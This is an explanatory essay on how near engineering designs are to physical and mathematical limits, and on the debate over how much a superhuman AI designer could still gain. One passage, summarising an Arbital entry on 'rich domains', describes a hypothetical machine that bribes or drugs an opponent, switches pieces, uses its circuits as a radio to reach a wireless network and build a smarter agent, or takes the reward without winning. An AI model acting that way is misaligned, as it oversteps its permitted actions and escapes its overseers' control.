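# How close human engineering is to its theoretical limits, and what a superhuman designer could still gain

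## What a theoretical limit is and how closeness to it is measured

A theoretical limit is the best value of some quantity that physics or a mathematical proof allows under stated assumptions. Heat engines, solar cells, error-correcting codes and sorting algorithms each have at least one. In some of these fields, decades of work have brought the best human designs close to the limit. A superhuman designer is any designer, in practice an AI system, that finds better designs than the best human teams. The question is how much such a designer could still gain in fields where human designs are already close to the limit.

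Checkers is the extreme case. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, notes that a program can consider all the options and find the best play, after which no further improvement is possible. Engineering seldom reaches such a point, because a machine is judged on its weight and price as well as its efficiency.

A large electric motor is a simpler example. ABB, a maker of industrial equipment, announced in 2025 that a 56-megawatt motor for an Indian steel plant had converted 99.13 per cent of its electricity into motion in tests. The company's previous record, from 2017, was 99.05 per cent, and its standard design reaches 98.64. The theoretical limit is 100 per cent, so no designer can get more than 0.9 per cent more motion from the same electricity. Yet ABB estimates that the buyer will save $5.9 million over 25 years by choosing the record motor over the standard one, and will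 earn back the extra cost in just over three months. These are a seller's figures, but the sums below show that the arithmetic is sound.

### Four things that engineers call limits

The firmest limits come from laws of nature. Under the second law of thermodynamics, an engine that takes in heat at one temperature and releases waste heat at a lower one can turn only part of the heat into work. The maximum fraction, called the Carnot efficiency, is one minus the ratio of the lower temperature to the higher, in kelvins. It does not depend on the working fluid or the mechanism, so a designer can raise it only by using a hotter source or a colder place to release the waste heat.

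*Detailed Balance Limit of Efficiency of p-n Junction Solar Cells* (Shockley and Queisser, 1961) describes an engineer who has never heard of the second law of thermodynamics. He could calculate the efficiency of any given steam plant quite well, but he could not work out how much better the plant might become with less friction in the bearings or improved heat exchangers.

Other limits are theorems. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that a noisy channel has a capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry data with as few errors as one likes. Sorting by comparison also has a limit. A list of n items can be in n! different orders, and each comparison of two items at best halves the number of orders still possible, so sorting the list takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case. For five items, log₂ 120 is about 6.9, so the minimum is seven. This limit doesn't apply to methods that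 sort numbers by reading their digits, because they don't compare items.

It also helps to check whether a limit has been proved. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, notes that most of the limits computer scientists cite for hard problems are conjectures, supported by strong evidence but unproven. His example of a proven limit is Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program ever stops. He adds that software developers still settle the question for particular programs whenever they review one another's code. The theorem rules out only a method that works for every program, which is rarely needed in practice.

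The best-known limit for solar cells, by contrast, was derived from a model. Shockley and Queisser calculated that a cell with a single junction can turn at most 30 per cent of sunlight into electricity, at a band gap (the least energy a photon needs to free an electron in the material) of 1.1 electronvolts. The physics is sound, but the model describes an idealised cell. In *Solar Energy Conversion and the Shockley-Queisser Model, a Guide for the Perplexed*, Guillemoles, Kirchartz and colleagues (2019) identify five assumptions behind the model and argue that the word "limit" makes sense only within them. The figure also depends on how the sun is described. It is 30 per cent for an idealised glowing body and 33 per cent for the spectrum that reaches the ground.

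Shockley and Queisser wrote that a solar converter with reflectors and other aids could in principle reach the limit imposed by the temperatures of the sun and the cell. That limit is 95 per cent at their values of 6,000 and 300 kelvins. Their own limit is near 30 per cent, and a design that avoids one of the five assumptions behind it could exceed that figure, but not 95 per cent.

Finally, people also use "limit" for a point where progress has merely stopped. Markov recalls that the semiconductor industry's roadmap once forecast 10 gigahertz for a generation of processors that in practice ran at 3 to 4. In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor because it used so much power in such a small area that cooling it was awkward, and the industry turned to chips with several cores instead. The obstacle was heat in the silicon technology of the day. Markov mentions quantum dots, tiny semiconductor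 structures that switch at terahertz rates, hundreds of times faster, although connecting them over any distance is a separate problem.

Researchers can go years mistaking a limit based on observation for a theoretical one. Before 1961, solar researchers accepted a limit as theoretical even though it relied on measured properties of existing materials, such as how long a freed electron survives. Shockley and Queisser objected that nothing in physics justified it. Room for improvement is the gap between the limit and current performance, so an error in the limit causes a proportionally larger error in that gap. Shockley and Queisser's limit was at most about 50 per cent higher over the range that mattered, but it could more than double the room for improvement in the best cells of the time, which were well below both limits.

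### Headroom and remaining loss

A measure is a quantity used to judge a design, such as efficiency, cost, speed or mass. If the best existing design reaches a fraction r of the theoretical limit on some measure, later designs can improve on it by at most a factor of 1/r, called the headroom. The headroom is 2 for a design at half its limit and 1.11 for one at 90 per cent. Where a smaller value is better, as with the energy a chip uses for each operation, r is the limit divided by the actual value, and the headroom is still 1/r.

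Remaining loss is what the design still wastes. It behaves quite differently from headroom, as a motor that draws 100 kilowatts shows:

| Efficiency | Motion delivered | Heat to remove | Headroom in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 kW | 10 kW | 1.111 |
| 98% | 98 kW | 2 kW | 1.020 |
| 99% | 99 kW | 1 kW | 1.010 |
| 99.9% | 99.9 kW | 0.1 kW | 1.001 |

Going from 98 to 99 per cent raises the output by about 1 per cent and halves the heat. The next step in the table raises the output by 0.9 per cent and cuts the heat tenfold. The motor's output is already close to its maximum, but its heat can keep falling by any factor without reaching zero. So someone who believes motors can hardly improve and someone who believes they can improve severalfold may both be quoting true figures about the same machine.

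Which figure matters depends on what the user pays for. For the electricity bill, it is the first. ABB's standard design would waste about 0.77 megawatts while delivering 56, and the record motor wastes 0.49, which is 36 per cent less. If the record motor runs without a break for 25 years, it saves 61 gigawatt-hours, which matches ABB's figure. That is a lot of money, but only half a per cent of what the plant will spend on running the motor.

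Heat matters more in an aircraft, which has to carry its own cooling. Current electric power systems for aircraft lose about 20 per cent of the energy as heat, roughly 5 per cent at each of four steps from generator to motor. Engineers in NASA's *HEATheR* project designed a system with half the conversion steps and a loss of 5 per cent. It is built around *HEMM*, a superconducting motor that NASA is still developing, with a target efficiency of 99 per cent and a third of the losses and weight of current aircraft machines. NASA expects the system to produce 75 per cent less heat and weigh 40 per cent less, with cooling equipment 60 per cent lighter. How much the user benefits from this fourfold cut in the remaining loss depends heavily on the rest of the machine. When the engineers put the system into models of whole aircraft, fuel use fell by only 3.3 per cent for a 150-seat airliner, but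 by 15 per cent for a 15-seat air taxi with tilting wings.

Headroom is also only an upper bound on what anyone can gain. In *Theoretical efficiency limits for energy conversion devices*, Cullen and Allwood (2010) measured the room for improvement against theoretical limits because surveys of known technology leave out designs that nobody has found yet. That makes theoretical limits the right measure for a superhuman designer, but they can overstate the possible gain. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, warns that there is no guarantee of ever attaining such limits, however ingenious the designers. Some limits are too distant to be useful to an engineer. Markov reports two estimates, calculated from basic physics, that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the transistors on a chip, could continue for another 150 or 600 years, when the industry itself expected 10 to 20. He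 calls limits of this kind loose, and finds that reasonably tight ones are rare in computing.

*Technical limits for energy conversion efficiency* (Paoli and Cullen, 2019) estimates limits that are closer to practice. Its technical limit allows for losses that no known physics or material can avoid, and ignores cost. For industrial motors of 10 to 200 kilowatts, the limit is about 98 per cent, compared with 96.8 per cent for the best on the market and 81 to 96 per cent for those in use. Such estimates are uncertain. For motors in shops and offices, the paper's table gives a technical limit of about 95 per cent but lists the best available product at 96.5 per cent, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

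Their work also separates the gap between equipment in use and the best on sale from the gap between the best on sale and the technical limit. If every engine, motor, boiler and lamp in the United Kingdom had worked at its technical limit in 2013, the country would have needed 25 per cent less energy. If each had matched the best model on sale, the saving would have been 16 per cent. Nearly two thirds of the possible gain could therefore have come from buying machines that already existed. Headroom as defined here excludes that part, since it is measured from the best design, not the average one.

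### Decibels and orders of magnitude

Communications engineers measure distance from a limit in decibels (dB), a logarithmic unit for ratios. A power ratio R is 10 × log₁₀ R dB, so 10 dB is a factor of ten, 3 dB is a factor of about two, and 0.1 dB is a difference of about 2.3 per cent.

Decibels are useful for expressing very small gaps. An error-correcting code adds redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can repair errors. Chung, Forney and colleagues (2001), in *On the design of low-density parity-check codes*, designed one with a calculated threshold within 0.0045 dB of the Shannon limit, so no other code could reduce the signal power needed by more than about 0.1 per cent. The calculation assumes that the blocks of data grow without limit. In a simulation with a somewhat simpler code and blocks of ten million bits, they came within 0.04 dB of the limit, or 0.9 per cent, which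 is almost exactly the gap between ABB's motor and its own limit.

People measure wide gaps in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. A chip that consumes 100 watts and has a billion logic gates, each switching three billion times a second, uses about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per switch. The Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit must produce, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The headroom is a factor of about 10,000, which is four orders of magnitude or 40 dB.

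The 1/r rule can mislead when the physics, rather than the unit, makes performance depend on the logarithm of a quantity. In an ideal solar cell, every freed electron that does not leave as current gives its energy back as light. In silicon cells, at most about 1 per cent do so, according to Guillemoles and colleagues. The cell's voltage depends on the logarithm of that fraction, so the apparent hundredfold headroom corresponds to only about 120 millivolts, less than a fifth of the voltage of a cell that delivers more than 600. A shortfall in current, by contrast, reduces the power almost in proportion, but the best silicon cells already reach 95 per cent of the ideal current. Guillemoles and colleagues therefore reject claims of closeness to the limit that rest on only one of these figures, especially as improving one often worsens another.

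### Two ways of counting efficiency

Efficiency is a fraction, and engineers disagree about its denominator. First-law efficiency divides the useful output by all the energy put in, while second-law (or exergy) efficiency divides it by the most that physics allows one to get from that energy. Exergy is the part of the energy that could become work in the given surroundings.

*Exergy Efficiency of Closed and Unsteady-Flow Systems* (Çengel and Kanoğlu, 2025) gives the example of a power plant that takes in heat at 900 kelvins, rejects waste heat at 300 kelvins, and turns 40 per cent of the heat it takes in into work. The Carnot limit at those temperatures is 67 per cent, so the plant achieves 60 per cent of what is possible. Its headroom, the ratio of the limit to the actual efficiency, is 1.67. Measured against 100 per cent efficiency, it would be 2.5.

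For a home boiler, the correction lowers the efficiency instead of raising it. Paoli and Cullen put the boiler's first-law efficiency at around 100 per cent and its second-law efficiency at about 15 per cent. The boiler keeps the fuel's energy but loses most of its capacity to do work. Fuel could do a great deal of work, whereas only 15 per cent of the heat in water at 60 °C could be turned into work when it is 10 °C outside (1 − 283/333). Paoli and Cullen nevertheless use the first-law figure because, they argue, a household wants warmth and has no use for work.

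That works for comparing one boiler with another, but it doesn't account for the fact that work can move heat as well as turn into it. The air conditioners in Paoli and Cullen's survey have efficiencies of 550 to 850 per cent because they move several units of heat out of a room for each unit of electricity they use. A heat pump warms a room by moving heat into it in the same way. The boiler therefore has a headroom of more than six as a way of heating a house, even though it has almost none left as a device for burning gas.

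## The case that physical limits leave a better designer little to gain

The Carnot limit is the same for a human engineer and a superhuman one. Some people conclude from facts like this that a superhuman designer would improve only modestly on the best human work. The parts of this argument come from four essays published between 2017 and 2025. Their authors disagree about much else, and at least one of them rejects the conclusion in its extreme form.

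### The same laws for every designer

Ted Sanders, an applied physicist who works at OpenAI, thinks people can partly foresee what a superintelligence would build, because it would face the same physical laws. He makes this case in *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* (2023), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. ANI is artificial narrow intelligence, which excels at one task such as chess, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, which could do most of what people do. A superintelligence might understand physics better than anyone alive, but it very likely wouldn't overturn laws that people already know. Inventions optimised against those laws "may end up looking familiar rather than alien".

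Sanders's main example is energy. A superintelligence would have to draw its energy from the sun, the Earth or the Moon, and move it around as fuel, electricity or light. The Carnot limit would apply to its heat engines as it does to ours. He suspects that whatever it built, even fusion plants or superconducting power lines, would be something people had at least considered.

Sanders cites as evidence AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind revealed in 2017. AlphaZero learned chess in less than a day without studying human games, and then beat Stockfish, the leading chess program of the time. Sanders emphasizes that it found no secret shortcut to winning and arrived at openings that people had played for centuries. Researchers who looked inside its neural network found many human concepts, such as the balance of pieces between the two sides. It also lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish. In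 his view, AlphaZero does what good human players do, only more effectively and consistently. A player whose moves are only slightly better can win nearly every game, so AlphaZero's lopsided record could reflect a small improvement in the moves themselves.

Sanders also argues that skill cannot make up for a large enough disadvantage. He puts AlphaZero's Elo rating at about 3,500 and a chess grandmaster's at about 2,500. If a pawn is worth about 200 points, playing without a queen should reduce AlphaZero to about 1,500. The grandmaster would then be 1,000 points ahead, which corresponds to an expected score of more than 99 per cent. Sanders derives this from ratings, not actual games, and the queen's value is a rough estimate scaled up from a pawn's.

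Chess may be a poor guide to engineering, because its rules are fixed and its board is small. One commenter pointed out that the best Go programs play openings that experts in 2015 thought were bad, and that human players have since copied them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that stronger minds gain more in domains more complicated and less well understood than chess. Another commenter, who like Yudkowsky offered no measurements, thought the opposite at least as likely, since the returns to intelligence might diminish sooner in a complicated domain. Yudkowsky gave the example that modern Russia could easily conquer the eleventh-century Earth. The commenter replied that this was obvious only if the Russians brought their whole economy, and that 200 people with only modern knowledge might fail.

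Sanders's prediction is also weaker than it may first appear. A design can look familiar and still be much better than its predecessors, and he says that a superintelligence's inventions may be superior to ours. He expects that a superintelligence asked for a fusion power plant would start from known ways of confining plasma, run imperfect simulations and choose experiments to improve its designs. Its simulations might be better than ours and its experiments more efficient, but he doesn't say by how much.

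The essay is excerpted from a longer paper that does give numbers, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). They estimate a 0.4 per cent chance that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, partly because the energy efficiency of chips is running up against the physics of semiconductors. They estimate that current hardware is about 100,000 times less efficient than the brain, in both energy and cost, and expect it to improve by a factor of at most about 100 within 15 years. Yet a hundredfold gain is large for a field that they describe as constrained by physics. If their figure for the brain is right, the brain shows that physics permits a further thousandfold gain, though perhaps not with transistors.

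Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that AGI is likely and that it could threaten humanity's existence. They think AGI is much more likely to transform the economy after 2043 than before.

### Errors that no one can remove

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that many real tasks have a high "irreducible error", which comes from randomness in the task itself, and that human performance is "essentially near that limit". Machines easily beat people at chess because people calculate slowly, but most work doesn't depend on fast calculation. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole.

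A common way to score forecasts shows what irreducible error means. Suppose an event has a true chance q of happening, and a forecaster gives it a probability p. The score is the square of the difference between p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. The average score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster can remove the second term by choosing p = q, but no forecast can remove the first. If the true chance is 70 per cent, a perfect forecaster has an average error of 0.21. Someone who says 60 per cent averages 0.22, so perfect forecasting would lower their error by less than 5 per cent.

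From this view, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will do no better, by any margin that matters, than trained people at forecasting political events such as elections. They are most confident of this when the people work in teams and have simple software to help them. They make the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

The prediction about persuasion covers only persuading people to act against their self-interest, which excludes many existing experiments. Some only asked people after a conversation whether they believed a claim. Others asked people to give up something small, such as donating a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. An AI could do very well in such tests without contradicting the prediction. Those who made the predictions also admit that it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such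 as limited patience when persuading, or poor calibration, which means being more or less confident in forecasts than one's record justifies. This makes the predictions harder to test, since an AI might win because it is more patient or better calibrated. Critics have nevertheless begun to test them against results, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes them as already falsified or soon to be.

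Irreducible error is also a less fixed limit than Carnot's, because the true chance in the formula depends on what the forecaster can know. An election that looks like a 70 per cent chance to someone who reads the newspapers may be a 95 per cent chance to someone with better polls. The lowest possible average score is 0.21 for the first forecaster and about 0.05 for the second. A superhuman forecaster could therefore gain by finding information that people miss, as well as by using the same information better. No theorem gives the largest share of people that anyone could persuade. Narayanan and Kapoor base their claim that people are near the limit on a general view of human abilities, not on a measured distance from it.

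They expect AI capabilities to increase indefinitely, and describe their essay as a picture of the median outcome, with no probabilities attached. They care about how AI compares with people who have AI to help them. By that standard, a team that used an AI to design a better engine would count as people using a tool.

### What intelligence cannot replace

A designer may also be held back by a lack of something other than skill. Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, borrows an idea from economics to describe this. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots is of little use once it has run out of planes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes to ask the same question about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with a task, and over what period? He calls the answer the marginal returns to intelligence, and guesses at five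 factors that limit it:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, hardware takes time to build, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are chaotic, so nobody can predict them far ahead.
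- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and the need to avoid harm slow down changes such as new medicines.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable, and erasing a bit takes a minimum of energy.

More precise measurements can bring rapidly diminishing returns when forecasting a chaotic system. Small errors grow exponentially, so the time over which a forecast stays useful rises only with the logarithm of its initial precision. If the error doubles every day, each thousandfold improvement in precision extends the forecast by only about ten days, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000.

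Waiting time similarly limits what a better designer can gain. Suppose a project takes ten years, with four spent on thinking and six on experiments. A designer who thinks infinitely fast would still need six years, which is 1.7 times as fast. Any further gain requires fewer or faster experiments. Amodei expects AI to achieve both over time, for example by finding ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or by building a bigger particle accelerator. He considers only the physical laws on his list to be absolute limits.

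For this reason Amodei supports part of the argument but not its conclusion. He considers AI systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He rejects the idea that such systems would transform the world within days, and finds it equally implausible that they would add very little. He doesn't think the second position is crazy, and notes that the writers Tyler Cowen and Matt Yglesias have raised it as a serious concern, though he doubts that they fully hold it. He believes that major discoveries in biology could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers. He cites the gene-editing tool CRISPR as a discovery delayed by the lack of an idea. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system on which it is based, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use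 it for general gene editing.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly puts more weight on the lack of experiments. *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017) claims that intelligence is "only one factor in progress" and uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Kelly writes that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's best would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He also writes that an AI could not read everything ever published about nuclear fission and then design a working fusion reactor in a day.

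Kelly argues that a superhuman designer couldn't simply replace the experiments with simulations, because a simulation runs faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and someone has to check in real time whether the omission matters. A simulation of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body. This is a good reason to doubt instant results in biology, where people don't yet know which details matter. The argument is weaker for engineering problems whose equations are well known. Predicting a motor's efficiency, for instance, doesn't require simulating each of its atoms.

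Kelly also argues that because temperature, space and speed are all finite, intelligence is probably finite too, and that people may already be at or near the maximum. But his argument doesn't show where that limit lies, and it could be far off, as the limits on Moore's law are.

Kelly's claims are about instant progress. He has no doubt that AI can speed up science, and he expects it to do so significantly, in part because it will ask questions that no human would. He also says he could be wrong about superhuman AI, which he gives a low but nonzero probability.

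### The argument in premises

Together, the four essays suggest an argument with four premises. Two are about physics and mathematics. The other two are about the present state of technology, and nobody can settle them by citing a law of nature.

| Premise | What it is about | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The laws of physics and the theorems of mathematics apply to every designer, however capable. | Physics and mathematics | Sanders; Amodei |
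| 2. For many of the measures by which people judge technology, these laws and theorems set a best possible value. | Physics and mathematics | Sanders on heat engines; Amodei on computation |
| 3. On most measures that matter, the best human designs are already close to that value. | How much of technology lies near a limit | Narayanan and Kapoor, for forecasting, persuasion and some other tasks that involve chance |
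| 4. Where human designs are still far from it, the main obstacle is a lack of time, data, experiments or permission. | What holds back the rest of technology | Kelly; Amodei, mainly for the short run |

If all four premises are true, it follows that a superhuman designer could improve only a little on the best human designs, at least while the obstacles in the fourth premise remain.

The first two premises are hard to deny, but applying the second requires care when a limit depends on a model's assumptions, as the solar cell limit does.

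The case depends mostly on the third claim, which holds for the efficiency of ABB's motor but not for the energy a chip uses per switch. None of the four essays defends it for technology as a whole, although the AI researcher Jacob Cannell has argued that even the brain and the living cell are close to their physical limits. Even well-chosen examples can't establish a claim about most of technology. That would take a count of fields, weighted by how much each one matters.

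The fourth premise is mainly about speed. If a discovery in particle physics needs a collider that takes twenty years to build, even the best designer may have to wait that long, but the delay won't make the discovery any smaller.

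## The case that limits are few and can be avoided

Those on the opposing side argue that only a few of the things people want from technology are subject to limits as firm as the Carnot limit on engines, which none of them expects a superhuman designer to beat. Where such a limit does apply, they say, a designer can often change the problem so that the limit no longer matters.

### Rich domains

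Tic-tac-toe has so few positions that a child can learn to play it perfectly. Two perfect players always draw, so even a superintelligence couldn't beat that child. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a domain "rich" if, unlike tic-tac-toe, it has too many strategies and too little pattern among them for people to find all the best ones. It must also be a domain where people can't easily prove, from what they know about how it works, that a given outcome is out of reach.

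Chess played strictly by the rules is rich mainly in the first way. Nobody can search all its games, but it is easy to prove that a bishop starting on a white square will never reach a black one. In a game between two people in a room, the players have more options. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, an unfinished entry on a website of explanatory articles, lists some of them. A player could choose a move likely to fool this particular opponent, bribe them with candy, drug them, or switch the pieces while they look away. A machine could use its own circuits as a radio, get onto a nearby wireless network and build a smarter agent there. The player could also get whatever winning was supposed to bring without winning the game.

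The rules of chess leave out the opponent's mind, the referees and the electronics, and a player could use any of them to affect the result without breaking a law of physics. Arbital claims that almost all real problems are like this, or may be for all anyone knows. It estimates, without giving a calculation, at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence with more than a very narrow set of options has strategies people could not foresee.

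The last item on the list is the important one for an engineer. A household that wants warmth can replace a nearly perfect boiler with a heat pump. ABB's motor can hardly be made more efficient, but its buyer wants steel, so a designer could change the process that the motor drives.

Even so, being unable to rule out a gain is not evidence that the gain exists. Arbital gives the example of a pebble thrown on Earth, which changes the gravitational pull on the Moon, but not in a way that seems to give the thrower any control. Widening the task also usually moves a limit further away without removing it. For example, making iron from ore takes a minimum amount of energy whatever the process.

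### The human level as a limit

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible. But it sees no reason to think that people have reached that limit, since human minds evolved on the savanna, where nothing rewarded estimating exact probabilities. It also doubts that there is a single human level, because the most skilled person in a village of 100 will usually lose to the most skilled in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world.

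In forecasting, the group argues, an observer in 1980 would have put the limit at the accuracy of professional pundits. An observer in 2010 would have put it at the accuracy of "superforecasters", the exceptionally accurate people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified, and one in 2020 at the accuracy of superforecaster teams. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away.

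A series of broken records shows that the earlier champions were not at the limit, but not how far today's champions are from it, because records keep falling by smaller amounts as performance approaches a limit. The AI Futures Project thinks there is probably some room to improve in forecasting, though perhaps not very much. It grants that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well, and that forecasting is more plausibly near a theoretical maximum than energy generation is.

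### Forecasting results in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about geopolitical forecasting concerned trained people, particularly in teams. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejected it because AI had overtaken the median member of the public, but the essay also reported that AI still trailed superforecasters by about 20 per cent.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. The Hindustan Times reports that AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, while people came third and fourth. The questions covered about four months and included the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Entrants earned more points the closer their forecasts were to the outcome and the longer they stayed close. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars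 on it.

The win doesn't test the prediction as worded. The people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the best forecasters, they don't compete as one trained team, and many of the questions have little to do with geopolitics. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) likens such results to exhibition matches, although its author works with a company whose AI competes in such contests.

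Earlier in the year, Metaculus ran a closer test, comparing a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of leading bots on 99 questions. It combined the forecasts within each team. A score of zero means that the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means that the bots were worse. The bots scored −1.25, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot.

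These questions also ranged well beyond geopolitics, but the bots did not outperform the professionals, which fits the prediction. If people are close to the limit, the bots' progress should stall soon after they draw level. If the bots pull well ahead in the next few tournaments, the prediction will be hard to defend.

Two other comparisons are inconclusive. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. It also suspects that some AI systems repeat prediction market prices, as one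 earlier model did almost exactly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, experts think AI is still worse than the top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

None of these contests measures the distance to the limit. Weather forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic, but nobody has a comparable figure for politics.

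### Persuasion results in 2026

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

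Elite debaters, four of them world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did. The AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points. The debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, which was still 4.1 points behind the AI.

Most of this lead came from speed. The debaters took 95 seconds to write each reply of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that machines win where people are too slow. They also have in mind people with simple automated tools, whereas the debaters could not paste in prepared text.

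In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence.

These experiments don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion as worded, since neither a new opinion nor a gift of 21 pence is clearly against a person's own interest. They do count against the broader claim that the best human persuaders are close to a limit, at least in short text conversations between strangers. But when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

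### Getting round a theorem

Another argument for limits on AI is that, for many tasks, the computing needed rises steeply as the task grows. The usual example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. The writer Ramez Naam argues that designing intelligence is probably a task of this kind, so an AI would need more computing for each improvement than for the last.

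Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that the theorems behind such arguments usually concern a method that always finds the exact best answer, even in the worst case. A designer can drop any of these requirements. Most real cases are much easier than the worst one, and programmers have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities. If an approximate answer will do, they can handle far more cities, and by 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible.

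Designers can also change the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a human worker at finding its way around, but engineers can put barcodes on the floor so that it can always read its location from them. And theorems of this kind describe how the work grows with the size of the task, not how long a given task takes. Two programs can slow down in the same way on larger tasks while one is a thousand times faster at every size.

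The world tour also supports the opposite view. Despite the theorem, programmers found a route so good that no designer can shorten it by more than about 0.05 per cent. A superhuman designer could still find such routes faster, or arrange deliveries so that fewer trips are needed.

Branwen answers that small gains can be valuable. Shipping companies keep only a few per cent of their revenue as profit, so one that removed the last 1 or 2 per cent of waste from its planning would have a major advantage over its rivals. Small gains can also multiply. If a designer makes each step of a ten-step process 10 per cent better, the whole process becomes 2.6 times as good. This works only where the steps have room to improve. If each step is already at 99 per cent of its limit, perfecting all ten improves the whole process by only about 11 per cent.

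Branwen concludes that complexity theory shows at most that neither people nor AIs are omnipotent. This is a good answer to anyone who treats a worst-case theorem as a limit on what AI can do. But it doesn't show how much better than people a superhuman designer would do, and human programmers already use most of these ways of avoiding the theorems' limits.

### Five points of disagreement

Evidence from particular fields can help to settle five points on which the two views differ:

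1. How close the best human designs are to their limits. Engineers can measure this wherever someone has worked out the limit.
2. Whether the limits hold, or depend on assumptions that a designer might be able to drop.
3. Whether the measure near its limit is the one that matters. Users may care more about another, such as weight, price or reliability.
4. How much of technology is near a limit at all. If Yudkowsky is right that almost every real domain is rich, people can seldom know that they are close to one.
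5. Whether a lack of ideas is what slows progress near a limit, or whether the obstacle is the cost of equipment, the time that experiments take, or the limit itself.

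## Error-correcting codes and the Shannon limit

Phones, disk drives and space probes rely on error-correcting codes to fix the errors that noise causes in messages. Engineers have come this close to a theoretical limit in few other fields, and they rarely know so exactly how close they are.

The simplest code sends every bit three times, and the receiver takes the majority. If the channel flips 11 per cent of bits at random, 3.4 per cent of the message will still be wrong. Repetition also slows transmission. Only a third of the transmitted bits carry the message, so the code has a rate of 1/3. Its block length, the number of bits it treats as one unit, is three. More repetition would reduce errors but also bring the rate closer to zero.

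### Shannon's theorem

It seems natural that near-perfect reliability should cost nearly all the speed. Shannon's 1948 theorem shows that it doesn't. At any rate below a channel's capacity, some code makes errors as rare as one likes, provided the blocks are long enough, and no code can do this at a rate above it. If a channel flips a fraction p of the bits, its capacity in message bits per transmitted bit is

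1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For p = 0.11, the capacity is 0.50, so one redundant bit per message bit is enough for reliable communication. Triple repetition adds two and still leaves many errors.

For a radio signal in steady background noise, the capacity in bits per second is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N),

where B is the bandwidth in hertz and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. A 20-megahertz channel whose signal is 100 times stronger than the noise can carry 133 megabits per second. Doubling the transmitter's power raises this only to 153. Doubling the bandwidth at the original power also lets in twice the noise, but the capacity still rises to 227. Engineers can therefore raise the limit by changing the channel. A better code can only bring the data rate closer to the capacity that the channel already has.

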